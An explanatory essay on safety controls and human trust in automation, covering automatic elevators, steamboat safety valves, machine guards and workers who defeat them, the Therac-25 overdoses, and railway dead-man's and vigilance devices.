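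The reporter tried the red button on the way down. The car stopped, and the voice said that someone had pressed the emergency button and that passengers should pull it back out if the emergency had passed. After a mechanical failure, the voice would say that an automatic protective device had stopped the car and that passengers should ring the alarm bell to notify the engineer. Popular Science reported a version in which passengers could talk to an engineer through the car's speaker. A 1960 reference book listed a message that began "Be calm".

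Most of the messages told people to press the button for their floor or let go of the door, and had little to do with danger. Otis introduced its own system, Elevoice, in 1955, and an engineering magazine described its purpose as eliminating confusion while passengers got used to elevators without attendants. Some of the people who walked out of an empty car may simply not have known how to work it.

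### What the early machines could not do

Henn interviewed Gray for his report, but Gray's own articles give technical reasons for much of the delay. *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, the first part of Gray's series in Elevator World, describes a design that Andrew Coyle of Washington, D.C., tried to patent in 1891. A passenger pressed a button once, and the car traveled to that floor and stopped. A switch under the car's floor detected the passenger's weight and disconnected the call buttons on the landings, so that nobody else could take control of the car. This safeguard also meant that the elevator could serve only one person or group at a time. If ten people in an office building called the elevator at once and each trip took a minute, the last would wait nine minutes to get in. An operator could have collected several of them on the way.

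Passengers also had to work the doors. Gray's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* lists eight steps for a single ride, including opening and closing the doors both when getting in and when getting out. In an 1895 design, the engineer Cyprien Mailloux planned a notice at each landing warning that the elevator would not work unless all the landing doors were closed. The interlock that enforced this rule kept people from falling into an open shaft, but one passenger who forgot to close a door could put the elevator out of service for the whole building. Mailloux therefore added an alarm that a waiting passenger could sound at the landing where the door was open.

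Early automatic elevators also had to move fairly slowly to stop reliably level with the landing, which was acceptable in a private house but not in a twenty-story office building.

Engineers solved these problems one by one. American Heritage dates Otis's automatic leveling device to 1915, while Gray places the solution in the early 1920s. In 1925, Otis engineers filed patents for what became known as collective control, in which the elevator stored every call and stopped for passengers in order as it traveled up or down. But in the version without an operator, people still had to work the doors by hand. Power doors were available, but Gray suggests they may have seemed too crude to be safe without an operator. In 1950 in Dallas, Otis put into service the first high-speed push-button elevators that needed no operator.

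Another part of Gray's series, Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, describes a 1925 Otis system in which the car could stop by itself for waiting passengers but still had an operator. The operator's panel had a safety switch that cut the power and applied the brakes, an emergency switch behind glass for running the car with its doors open in a fire, and a handwheel for reversing direction. Gray reads these controls as a sign that the inventors themselves were reluctant to remove the operator completely, especially from large buildings with fast elevators.

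### Wages and the union's case

Building owners had a financial reason to automate long before the 1945 strike. A 1927 Otis paper cited by Gray estimated that running two elevators day and night took four operators, who together cost about $4,000 a year. Some owners bought "dual control" elevators, which operators ran during rush hours and passengers ran the rest of the time. This suggests that owners were willing to let passengers run an elevator when traffic was light enough for the machine to handle.

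The operators' unions argued that their members protected tenants. Martin Dwyer, president of a Chicago local with 4,000 members, said that operators could have prevented assaults, robberies and even murders in apartment buildings, according to a 1953 newspaper report reproduced in Pessimists Archive's *Chicago Union Opens Drive Against Automatic Elevators*. He said that operators carried badges and had certain police powers. He also said that automatic elevators would not lower anyone's rent.

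Dwyer had jobs to protect, and he gave no figures on crime in the report. But he raised a real problem that better machinery could not solve. A passenger alone with a stranger may want an operator there even if the elevator never breaks down. Stopping the car between floors would trap the two together, though an alarm bell or a telephone would help a little.

The campaign failed. According to the same report, manufacturers said Chicago led the nation in installing fully automatic elevators in office buildings. The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* reports the economist James Bessen's later finding that automation had since eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 census, elevator operator.

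### How much of the delay fear explains

Fear probably explains only a small part of the fifty-year delay. Until the mid-1920s, no automatic elevator could handle the traffic in a busy office building. For the next 25 years, passengers still had to work the doors in cars without operators. Few new office towers went up during the Depression and the war, so there were few places to install anything better. The clearest evidence of fear dates from the 1950s, when owners had suitable elevators but kept operators in them anyway. That period was short. By 1953, a patent application quoted in Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* was describing automatic and semi-automatic elevators as "rapidly increasing in popularity", although the inventor was hoping to sell equipment for them.

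An earlier strike supports this reading. About 17,000 New York operators stopped work in April 1920, and many people climbed the stairs because they were afraid to run the elevators themselves. Their fear was well founded, since the elevators were hand-controlled and newspapers reported several deaths in cars run by untrained people. Owners could not install fast automatic elevators because none were on sale. In 1945, the technology was almost ready, and that year's strike gave owners a new reason to want it, since a building that depended on operators could close without warning.

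Fear may have somewhat slowed the adoption of driverless elevators before the 1950s. IEEE REACH's *The Electric Elevator* (2019) says that people worried about electricity and tall buildings, and worried more when electric elevators combined the two. It also says that electric elevators needed considerable technical progress. Nobody seems to have counted how many passengers walked out of driverless elevators in 1900, so it is hard to say how many owners would have bought them if passengers had been less afraid.

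How much the visible controls helped is also uncertain. The stop button cannot have been the decisive novelty, because Mailloux's 1894 design already had one in the car and another on the landing. The Phantom Voice was new, but only one of the ten elevators in the National Distillers Building had it, and there is no record of whether people avoided the other nine. Passengers may have relaxed mainly because they rode automatic elevators every day and nothing bad happened, though the controls probably made the first few rides easier.

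### An experiment on slight control

A forecasting experiment provides better evidence that a little control makes people more willing to use a machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who had named algorithm aversion in earlier work, published the experiment in 2018. They asked 288 people to predict how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a math test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

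Only 32% of participants chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, but 76% chose it when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles. Among participants who could instead overrule the model on 10 of the 20 students, 73% chose it. The groups with some control also made more accurate predictions and earned more money, because more of them used the model.

A second study, with 816 people online, varied the amount of control. Of those who could not change the model's predictions, 47% chose to use it. The share was 71% among those who could change predictions by 10 percentiles, 71% for 5 percentiles, and 68% for 2. Adjusting a forecast by 2 percentiles makes almost no difference when it is typically wrong by 17.5. People seem to have wanted some control over the result without caring much about the amount.

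In a third study, 818 people made ten predictions by an assigned method, learned how accurate they had been, and chose a method for ten more. Among those who had been allowed to adjust the model in the first round, 30% then chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had not been allowed to. Owners had hoped for a similar effect from the talking elevator, that people would stop needing help once they were used to the machine. Some of the difference may be because the second group had made no predictions of their own in the first round, so they had not learned how bad they were at predicting.

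These results apply to elevators only loosely. Participants risked a small bonus and could adjust every forecast, whereas a passenger may never touch the stop button. People also want control over forecasts made by humans. In another study, the option to make small changes raised the share of people who would use another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who would use the algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

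### Reassurance and protection

A control can reassure people without making them much safer. If an elevator's cable breaks, the brake has to act before a passenger could find the red stop button. Doors are a more common danger, and an Otis advertisement in The Hong Kong & Far East Builder describes electronic sensors that reversed the doors before they touched anyone. Passengers operate neither device and may not know the brake exists. The stop button does stop the car, so it offers some protection as well as reassurance.

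The elevator's "door close" button is the best-known example of a button that supposedly offers only reassurance. Many articles claim that 80% of these buttons do nothing. Computers Are Bad's *the door close button* (2023), a newsletter essay, traces the figure to a 2014 radio program, which got it from the curator of an elevator museum. A 2016 New York Times article spread the idea further. CBS News' *'Door Close' Buttons On Most Elevators Don't Actually Work* reports that the head of an elevator trade group said in the Times article that riders could no longer make the doors close faster. But a copy of the article at News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news stories, acknowledges that no figures were available on how many of the buttons still worked.

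The more likely explanation is a legal minimum on how long the doors stay open. American accessibility rules give people with crutches or wheelchairs time to reach the car. According to the U.S. Access Board, the doors must stay fully open for at least three seconds, and at least five seconds must pass between the arrival signal and the moment they start to close. The five-second minimum rises with distance from the call button, at a rate of 1.5 feet per second, so a passenger 15 feet away gets ten seconds. Corada, a compliance consultancy, confirms that pressing "door close" cannot shorten these times. Installers want fast service and often set the doors to close as soon as the law allows, which leaves no extra time for the button to cut.

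Fire crews still need the door-close button, because in firefighters' mode the doors do not close automatically. That design keeps the elevator from leaving a firefighter stranded. Inspectors test this mode, so an elevator with a disconnected button should fail. Computers Are Bad also describes a trial of the button at two hospitals, where the doors normally stay open for close to 20 seconds to let beds through. When the button was pressed after about ten seconds, the doors closed promptly. Two hospitals are a tiny sample, but the result fits the rules. For most riders the button does nothing most of the time, though there is no good evidence that manufacturers install it to fool them.

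Crosswalk buttons in New York are closer to placebos, but they too began as working controls. When the city moved to computer-controlled traffic lights, it left most of the old buttons in place to save money. CNN reports that only about 750 still worked in 2004. The psychologist Ellen Langer, who developed the idea of an "illusion of control", says in CNN's *Illusion of control* that buttons like these still have a psychological effect.

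Buttons that do nothing can also make people doubt the ones that work. Traffic engineers in Philadelphia and Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, told WHYY's *Streetsplainer* that their crosswalk buttons work, or at least should, although many people assume otherwise. At some crossings the walk signal comes only if someone presses the button, so a pedestrian who has learned to ignore it may give up waiting and cross against the light.

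## Guards, interlocks and emergency stops on machinery

Factory workers have to work with guards and interlocks every day, whereas an elevator passenger can ignore the stop button for years. Workers often disable guards and interlocks that get in their way, much as steamboat crews disabled the safety valves on their boilers in the early nineteenth century.

### The boiler safety valve

A safety valve releases steam from a boiler before the pressure gets high enough to burst it. In a common early design, a weight on a lever holds a plug down over a hole in the boiler, and the valve opens when the steam pushes up harder than the lever pushes down. Suppose the plug covers 4 square inches and sits 2 inches from the lever's pivot, and a 40-pound weight hangs 20 inches from the pivot. The lever multiplies the weight by ten and presses on the plug with 400 pounds, so the valve opens at 100 pounds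 per square inch. If the engineer slides the weight out to 24 inches, the valve stays shut until the pressure reaches 120 pounds per square inch.

A safety valve works without an operator, but anyone who can reach its weight can weaken the protection. Steamboat engineers weighted valves down to get more power from higher pressure and to keep up steam at landings. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains that boats typically kept making steam while they took on passengers, because rebuilding pressure took valuable time. On older boats, the main drive shaft powered the pumps that fed water to the boilers, so the pumps stopped when the boat did. The water level then fell, and the fire heated and weakened the exposed metal. Most explosions happened at or near docks.

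Even a safety valve that nobody has tampered with cannot prevent every boiler explosion, because weakened metal may burst at a pressure the valve allows. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* reports that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, blew up boilers in an abandoned quarry in the 1830s and found that a slow rise in pressure could be just as deadly as a sudden one. The experiments tested a belief among steamboat men on the western rivers that only a sudden rise could cause an explosion.

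People mistrusted steam boilers and the men who ran them. *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005), a web page about software, quotes the historian Richard Hills on an 1803 explosion at Greenwich, England, that confirmed people's distrust of high-pressure engines. The boy trained to work the engine had gone to catch eels, and a laborer had stopped it without releasing the safety valve. The engine's designer, Richard Trevithick, gave his later boilers two valves, only one of which the operator could adjust. In 1817 a panel advising Philadelphia's city council recommended two valves for steamboats, one of them locked, but the state legislature ignored the proposal.

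### The steamboat laws of 1838 and 1852

In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. Congress responded in July with the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. Whenever a boat stopped, its master had to open the safety valve to keep the pressure close to its normal running level, or pay a $200 fine. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labor, and in lawsuits an explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Inspectors had to examine boilers every six months, but the act gave them no standards to apply, and the boat's owner paid them $5 for each inspection. Langlois and his coauthors describe many of these inspections as perfunctory or fraudulent.

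The act that Congress passed in August 1852 gave crews and owners less discretion. Government inspectors had to test boilers every year by filling them with water under pressure. Water is safer than steam because it hardly expands if the metal gives way. For high-pressure boilers, the test pressure was one and a half times the working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch in new boilers. Inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots. Anyone who intentionally loaded or obstructed a safety valve, "whether acting under orders or not", faced a $200 fine and up to 18 months in prison.

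The text of the steamboat act only let inspectors take one safety valve out of the crew's control if they thought safety required it, although Langlois and his coauthors write that the act required a locked valve. Some crews still resented the new rules. In December 1852, Scientific American's *Action against the New Steamboat Law* reported that a number of captains, pilots and engineers had signed a petition for the law's repeal.

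The number of explosions fell sharply after the 1852 act. The rates and mileages that Langlois and colleagues give for the western rivers imply 16 explosions and 238 deaths in 1852, then 5 explosions and 10 deaths in 1853. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia article, reports more than 700 deaths in the eight months before the act, but that figure may include disasters on other waters. Deaths on the western rivers were back above 100 in 1860, although boats were carrying many more people by then.

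It is less clear how much of the improvement was due to the law. The historian John Burke argued in 1966 that the unregulated industry had failed and that federal regulation was the remedy. Langlois and his coauthors dispute that the industry had failed. By their figures, explosions averaged about 44 per billion miles traveled by passengers and crew in 1825–1829 and about 9 in 1845–1852, so most of the improvement came before the second law. The 1838 law had no measurable effect. The average for 1853–1860 was about 2.3, well below the rate projected from the earlier trend, but the gap narrowed from 77% in 1853 to 42% in 1860.

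They credit the water-pressure tests with most of the drop after 1852. Nobody can tell how much the locked valves contributed, because the act introduced many measures at once. Pumps that kept feeding the boilers while a boat was stopped had also come into wide use shortly before.

### How an emergency stop works

On a modern factory machine, the emergency stop is usually a red, mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background. While the machine runs, current flows through closed contacts behind the button to a safety relay, a switching device that lets power reach the motors. Pressing the button drives a plunger against the contacts and forces them apart. The plunger is rigid because contacts sometimes weld together, and a spring may be too weak to separate them. When the current stops, the relay either cuts the power at once or starts a controlled stop. The button latches when pressed and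 keeps the machine off until someone twists or pulls the button out. Even then, the machine must not move until someone gives a separate start command.

An emergency stop button often has two sets of contacts on separate circuits. A safety relay stops the machine if either circuit opens, and prevents a restart until both have opened and closed again. If one set of contacts sticks, the other still stops the machine, and the fault is revealed when the relay does not reset.

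Cutting the power immediately is not always the fastest way to stop a machine. A heavy saw blade may coast for a minute or more after losing power. A controlled stop uses the motor to brake the blade and cuts the power once it is still. This is safer as long as the motor's controls work, so designers have to consider what happens if those controls have failed.

Emergency stops have two main weaknesses. Someone has to notice the danger and reach the button, which usually takes longer than a press takes to crush a hand. Pressing the button also does not make a machine safe to enter, because a raised part can still fall, compressed air can move a piston, and a colleague can reset the button. A worker who has to go inside should isolate the machine by locking off its power and keeping the key. SOE, a British society of engineers, warns that people rely far too much on interlocks and emergency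 stops instead. It gives the example of an operator who relied on the emergency stop when entering a large shredding machine to solve a problem.

### Guards, light curtains and two-hand controls

Opening an interlocked guard operates a switch that stops the machine, whether or not anyone has noticed a danger. The machine cannot start again until the guard is closed. If the machine takes a long time to stop, a lock holds the guard shut until the dangerous parts are still. The switch works best when the moving guard forces the contacts apart, as the plunger does in an emergency stop.

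A closed guard does not prove that nobody is inside. On a large machine, a colleague might close the gate behind a worker, so designers put the reset button outside, where the person pressing it can see the whole area. Interlocks can also break, and SHP's *How interlocked guards often fail* warns that two faults can mask each other. This can happen when several doors share a relay. Suppose one of the two contacts on door A sticks. When someone opens door A, the relay detects that only one circuit has opened and blocks a restart. If someone then opens and closes door B, which works properly, both circuits open and close, the relay resets, and the machine runs with a faulty switch on door A. If the other contact on door A later sticks too, opening that door will not stop the machine.

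Light curtains suit jobs in which the worker has to reach into the machine every few seconds. A row of infrared beams crosses the opening, and the machine stops when a hand blocks one of them. The curtain has to be far enough from the danger for the machine to stop before the hand arrives. Engineers commonly assume that a hand moves at 2 meters per second, so if the curtain and the machine together take 0.2 seconds to respond and stop, the curtain must be at least 40 centimeters away. Engineers add distance if the beams are so widely spaced that fingers can pass between them. A light curtain is useless on a press that cannot stop partway through its stroke. It also cannot stop flying metal or detect a person standing behind it.

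Two-hand controls keep the operator's hands away from the danger by requiring her to press two buttons at nearly the same time and hold both until the dangerous movement is over. The buttons are too far apart for one hand to press both, and she must release them before the next cycle. The controls don't protect anyone else, such as a helper who reaches in from the side.

### Robots and the people who go near them

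Robots created a new difficulty because a motionless robot may only be waiting for its next instruction. On January 25, 1979, a one-ton robot that fetched parts from storage racks killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan. Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023) write in *Robots Are Already Killing People* that workers had decided the robot was too slow and that Williams was asked to climb into a rack to help. The robot kept working silently and hit him in the head. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, his family claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury ordered the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, to pay them $10 million.

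Kenji Urada died in 1981 at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Japan, after going to check a robot that had malfunctioned. In his case, the safety fence had an interlock. According to press accounts of the time, opening the gate would have cut the robot's power, but Urada went over the fence and accidentally started the robot. Its arm pushed him against another machine. Both men died while dealing with a robot that was not working as it should, which is when a worker has the most reason to go near it.

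Someone who teaches a robot a new movement often has to stand beside it with the power on, so a fence and an interlocked gate are not enough. The operator therefore carries a control unit with a three-position enabling switch. The robot can move only while she holds the switch in its middle position, and it stops if she lets go or squeezes harder. An ordinary dead-man's control stops a machine only on release, but a frightened person may clench her hand instead of opening it. The switch protects its holder, so anyone else inside the fence needs one too. Robot standards limit speed during this kind of work to 250 millimeters per second. At that speed, a robot moves about 12 centimeters if its operator takes half a second to react.

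American industry adopted a national robot safety standard in 1986, and the international standard, ISO 10218, followed in 1992. These standards made fences, interlocked gates and slow manual operation normal practice. The 2011 revision of ISO 10218 also set out ways for people and robots to share a space, such as slowing the robot as a person approaches or making it too weak to hurt anyone it touches. A separate document in 2016 gave limits for the force and pressure of such contact on different parts of the body.

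The 2025 revision brought those limits into the main standard. It also specified in more detail how reliable each safety function must be, and added cybersecurity requirements, since an intruder who can change a robot's settings might disable its safeguards. It refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because a robot arm that is safe enough to work beside people becomes dangerous if it is holding a knife.

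### How often workers defeat safeguards

Safety engineers say a safeguard has been "defeated" when someone disables or bypasses it. Most figures on how common this is come from Germany. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, asked about 1,000 safety experts for estimates and examined about 200 machines in detail. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines*, report that the experts estimated that workers in metalworking companies had permanently defeated 14% of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23%.

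A press release from DGUV, the association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives the same total of 37% as a share of machines rather than devices. The distinction matters because a machine may have several devices. If workers disabled one of four guards on every machine, a quarter of the guards but all of the machines would be affected.

The insurers surveyed another 839 people, mostly safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, respondents estimated on average that safeguards were permanently defeated on 10% of machines and temporarily defeated on 17.2%, or 27.2% in total. Permanent defeat is especially dangerous because people may use the machine without knowing that its safeguards have been defeated.

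The surveys give no good evidence that defeating has declined, even though the estimate fell from 37% to 27% and 57.3% of the respondents thought that it had become less common over the previous decade. The 2006 figure was for metalworking, while the later one covers many industries. In wood and metal companies, the later estimate was 39.6%. The surveys also found their respondents in different ways, the first in training centers and the second partly through trade fairs and social media.

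Both German totals are largely expert estimates, and individual answers varied widely. The estimates may be too low because safety professionals miss what workers hide from them. They may also be too high if people who worry about the problem were more likely to answer.

The number of resulting injuries is even less certain. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022), a news item from a French organization that follows occupational risks in Europe, puts it at about 10,000 a year, some of them fatal. The survey's report does not include this figure, and DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* refers only to thousands of accidents. At the time of the 2006 study, the insurers' published statistics did not identify accidents caused by tampering. In the later survey, 25.7% of respondents knew of at least one such accident in their own company or a company they supervised.

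Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) commissioned a study of computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal parts by following a program. *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* reports that managers, supervisors and operators all regarded defeating interlocks as normal. HSE warns that the study was small and may not represent the whole industry. But in a prosecution described by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, an HSE inspector also called disabled interlocks a common failure in engineering companies. In that case, a machine running without its guards had flung out pieces of metal. With the guards in place, it could have turned at only 50 revolutions per minute, too slowly to throw metal out.

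### Why workers do it

Most workers who defeat a safeguard seem to be trying to get a job done. In the later German survey, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults as tasks for which people most often defeated safeguards, and just over half named setting up and repairing machines. Workers doing these jobs need to see the moving parts up close. In some of the 202 cases that Lüken and colleagues studied, the job was impossible with the safeguard working. Most of the machines were recently built and carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European rules, so old equipment was not the main problem.

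Workers defeat some kinds of safeguard much more than others. In the later survey, 45.4% of respondents said people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as interlocked doors. The figure was 32.1% for fixed guards and 14.9% for light curtains, two-hand controls and similar devices. DGUV attributes the lower figure to workers finding these devices less of a hindrance. A light curtain, for example, does not block the view.

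Workers' incentive to bypass a safeguard also depends on the task. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a checklist of possible incentives, which safety staff tried out in four companies. At one company, where workers could watch a machine run from outside its enclosure, the staff found no incentive to defeat the interlock and rated the probability that workers would do so as low. At another, clearing a jammed conveyor meant getting past an interlocked enclosure, and the staff marked more than 40 incentives. They rated the probability as high for this task, but only moderate for the weekly cleaning of the same conveyor. These ratings are judgments, and the staff had no counts of actual tampering to check them against.

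Workers also underestimate the danger of tampering. The operators in Lüken's cases rated it lower than inspectors did. Experience reinforces this view, because a worker who defeats a guard usually finishes sooner, comes to no harm and hears no complaint. Some of the workers in the British study mistrusted the guards' purpose, much as the Luddites mistrusted the purpose of some machines. They thought the guards were there mainly to protect the manufacturer from legal trouble.

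### The part played by managers

In the later German survey, 50.7% of respondents said that a superior had known about a defeated safeguard. Respondents in companies where managers tolerated the practice estimated that it affected 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. In those companies, 36.8% of respondents reported that it had caused an accident, compared with 17.9% elsewhere.

DGUV concludes that managers have a huge influence. They probably have some, but the comparison cannot show how much. Respondents who know their factories well may be more likely to hear about tolerant managers, defeated guards and accidents. Company size may also explain part of the difference, since small companies had both more tolerant managers and more defeated safeguards. And a manager may tolerate tampering because the machine is hard to use without it.

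About a fifth of respondents (21.3%) had seen a manufacturer's staff defeat safeguards while installing or servicing a machine. DGUV's press release on the 2006 study reports that some suppliers also described how to tamper with their machines and provided the tools.

### Removing the reason to defeat a guard

A stronger lock addresses the operator's behavior but not the jam he has to clear. DGUV argues that poor safety design is the most common reason workers defeat safeguards. It considers a machine unsafe if it gives them a strong incentive to do so, and believes companies should not run such a machine.

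The usual remedy is to give the machine a special mode for the awkward job, in which the guard can stay open but the machine moves slowly and only while the worker holds down a control. She can then see what she is doing and still stop the machine quickly. If she opens the guard only to look inside, a clear window or a camera may be enough. A machine that jams less also needs fewer interventions. Buyers can ask operators to try out a machine before ordering it, although only 56.3% of respondents in the later survey said their companies considered the risk of defeat when buying.

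These measures make sense given workers' reasons for defeating guards, but most of the evidence for them is opinion. The respondents favored "intelligent" safeguards, such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine (72.4%), and a clear commitment from management (66.9%). A better test would compare how often workers defeated the guards on the same machines before and after a design change.

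### The Therac-25

Manufacturers can also remove an interlock by leaving it out of a new model, as Atomic Energy of Canada Limited did with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and at least three of them died as a result. The computer scientists Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard account of the accidents in 1993.

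The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by AECL, could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, which had to be between the beam and the patient. Earlier models had hardware interlocks that prevented the strong beam from firing when the equipment was in the wrong position. AECL did not duplicate all of these interlocks in the Therac-25 and relied mostly on software instead.

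In March 1986, an operator of a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to the code for electrons. The screen showed the correction, but part of the software did not register it because the machine was still setting its magnets, which took about eight seconds. The machine fired the strong beam without the target in place, then stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not usefully explain. The operator was used to frequent harmless faults, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second overdose. The intended dose was 180 rads. Later estimates of what he received ranged from 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and he died five months later.

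A different software error caused the Therac-25 radiation therapy accident in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program checked the position of the equipment only if a counter was not zero. The counter could only hold numbers up to 255, so every 256th increment returned it to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam could fire with the equipment in the wrong position. This kind of error is very hard to find by testing because the machine works correctly almost every time.

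AECL had been confident in the software and left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis, reasoning that it had tested the software extensively and that programs do not wear out. After an overdose in Ontario in July 1985, its engineers could not reproduce the fault. They blamed a small switch, changed how the machine checked its position, and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. The Tyler accidents happened the following spring.

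An older model, the Therac-20, provides the best evidence that hardware interlocks would have helped. Its software contained the same error that caused the overdoses in Tyler, but its independent protective circuits shut the beam off, and users noticed only blown fuses. In 1987 AECL agreed to many changes to the Therac-25, including an independent hardware circuit to shut off the beam and a sensor that let the operator see the position of the equipment without relying on the computer.

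## Railway devices that stop the train when the driver fails

A train driver can faint, doze off or miss a signal, and a fast passenger train may need a kilometer to stop. For about 150 years, railways have been adding devices that brake the train when its driver does not. Most are meant to catch the driver's failures, unlike the interlocks missing from the Therac-25, which would have caught a fault in the machine. Each railway device left some failures uncovered, and railways often installed the next one only after a fatal accident.

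### The automatic air brake

George Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869. The driver sent compressed air down a pipe that ran the length of the train, and the air pushed the brake shoes against the wheels. If the pipe broke or the train came apart, the air escaped and the brakes stopped working.

Unlike his earlier brake, Westinghouse's automatic brake of 1872 applies when air pressure drops. A pump on the locomotive keeps a pipe along the train full of compressed air, and each car stores some of it in a tank. While the pressure in the pipe stays up, a valve on each car keeps the brakes off. When the pressure drops, the valve lets air from the tank apply the brakes. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe, but a burst hose or a broken coupling has the same effect, so the brake is fail-safe. Any device that can open the pipe can also stop the train, and many later safeguards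 work this way.

Some railways were slow to adopt automatic brakes. In June 1889 an excursion train stalled on a hill near Armagh, in Ireland. Its brakes worked only while the carriages were connected to the engine, so the rear carriages rolled back down the hill when the crew uncoupled them, and hit another train. About 80 people died, and later that summer Parliament made automatic brakes compulsory on passenger trains.

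Air brakes are less dependable on a parked train, because the air eventually leaks away. In July 2013 firefighters shut down the engine of an oil train parked above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. With the engine off, the locomotives' air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the driver had set too few handbrakes to hold the train without them. The train rolled into the town and killed 47 people.

### Dead-man's controls and the Waterfall accident

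A steam locomotive had a fireman who could usually stop the train if the driver collapsed. Electric trams and subway trains often had only one person at the controls, so their builders added a dead-man's handle or pedal, which cut the power and applied the brakes when the driver released it. However, a driver who collapsed onto the control could keep it in place.

On January 31, 2003, a passenger train from Sydney to Port Kembla left Waterfall station in New South Wales, accelerated at full power and overturned at about 117 kilometers per hour on a curve with a speed limit of 60. The driver and six of the 47 passengers died. A special commission of inquiry concluded that the driver had suffered a cardiac arrest and that the weight of his legs had kept the dead-man's pedal set, according to a summary at Research Data Australia.

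The pedal had a protection that many others lack, because it had to stay in a middle position, like the enabling switch on a robot's control unit. But according to *Waterfall*, the NSW Ministry of Transport's official investigation report, setting the pedal took 84 to 96 newtons of force, and holding it there took only about half as much. A resting leg can easily supply that smaller force, which is roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram bag.

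The railway had known since 1988 that a driver's legs might be heavy enough to hold the deadman pedal in place, because an instructor had written that his own would. The manufacturer replied that it could not reproduce this. In 1991 it calculated that a driver would have to weigh more than 115 kilograms to do so, and the driver at Waterfall weighed about 118. After the accident, police volunteers of his height and weight sat in a simulator and held the pedal in place without trying to. Some drivers also wedged the pedal with a flagstick, much as factory workers bypass the guards on machines. Investigators found marks consistent with this in all 29 cars they sampled.

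The train also had a guard at the other end, who could have applied the emergency brake. He realized something was wrong only when the train failed to slow at the usual place, and by then it was too late. The railway counted on guards to step in if a driver collapsed but had not trained them to recognize a runaway train. Drivers often exceeded the speed limit on that stretch, so the speed may have seemed normal to him. The investigators also found that some guards were reluctant to challenge a driver, even about safety.

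### Vigilance devices

A vigilance device makes the driver do something at intervals to show that he is still alert, which a driver slumped over a pedal cannot do. When the device's timer runs out, a light comes on. If the driver does not respond, a buzzer sounds, and if he still does nothing, the device applies the brakes.

The New South Wales railway had fitted vigilance devices to its locomotives and several other kinds of train, but not to its suburban trains. The Waterfall driver's last probable action came about 68 seconds before the train reached a signal on the approach to the curve. A study for the commission concluded that the device on one of the railway's other trains would have slowed this one enough to keep it upright. But the NSW Ministry of Transport warned that a train in another place could reach a dangerous speed before the device finished its cycle, so it advised against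 treating vigilance devices as a complete substitute for dead-man's controls, which react at once. Regulators published quarterly reports on the inquiry's recommendations until 2020, according to *Waterfall rail accident*, a page from ONRSR, Australia's rail safety regulator.

Drivers can also learn to respond without thinking. If a buzzer sounds once a minute, a driver has to silence it 480 times in an eight-hour shift, and the movement may become so automatic that he makes it while drowsy or distracted. More advanced devices reset the timer whenever the driver uses another control, so he hears the buzzer mainly when he has been inactive. They also shorten the interval at higher speeds. Carmakers face a similar problem in checking that drivers of partly automated cars are paying attention.

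### Train stops and red signals

An alert driver can still miss a red signal. Subways addressed this early with the train stop, which the Boston Elevated Railway introduced to North America in 1901. When a signal is red, an arm stands up beside the track. If a train passes, the arm strikes a lever on the train and opens its brake pipe. On the London Underground, a spring raises the arm and compressed air lowers it, so a loss of air leaves the arm in the stop position.

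The train stop acts only after the train has passed the signal, so there must be enough empty track beyond the signal for the train to stop. That is practical on a subway, but on a main line the distance might be a kilometer or more. At high speed, the impact can also damage the equipment. Many main-line railways used warnings instead. In Britain, a horn sounded in the cab as the train approached a yellow or red signal, and the train braked unless the driver pressed a button to acknowledge it. On busy lines, drivers pressed the button many times a day. In October 1999, a driver leaving London's Paddington station acknowledged the warning for a red signal near Ladbroke Grove, then drove past the signal and collided with another train, killing 31 people.

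British railways then installed the Train Protection and Warning System, mostly by the end of 2003. In front of many signals, two transmitters on the track form a speed trap. If a train gets from the first to the second too quickly to stop in time, the system applies the brakes. Another pair at the signal itself stops any train that passes it at red.

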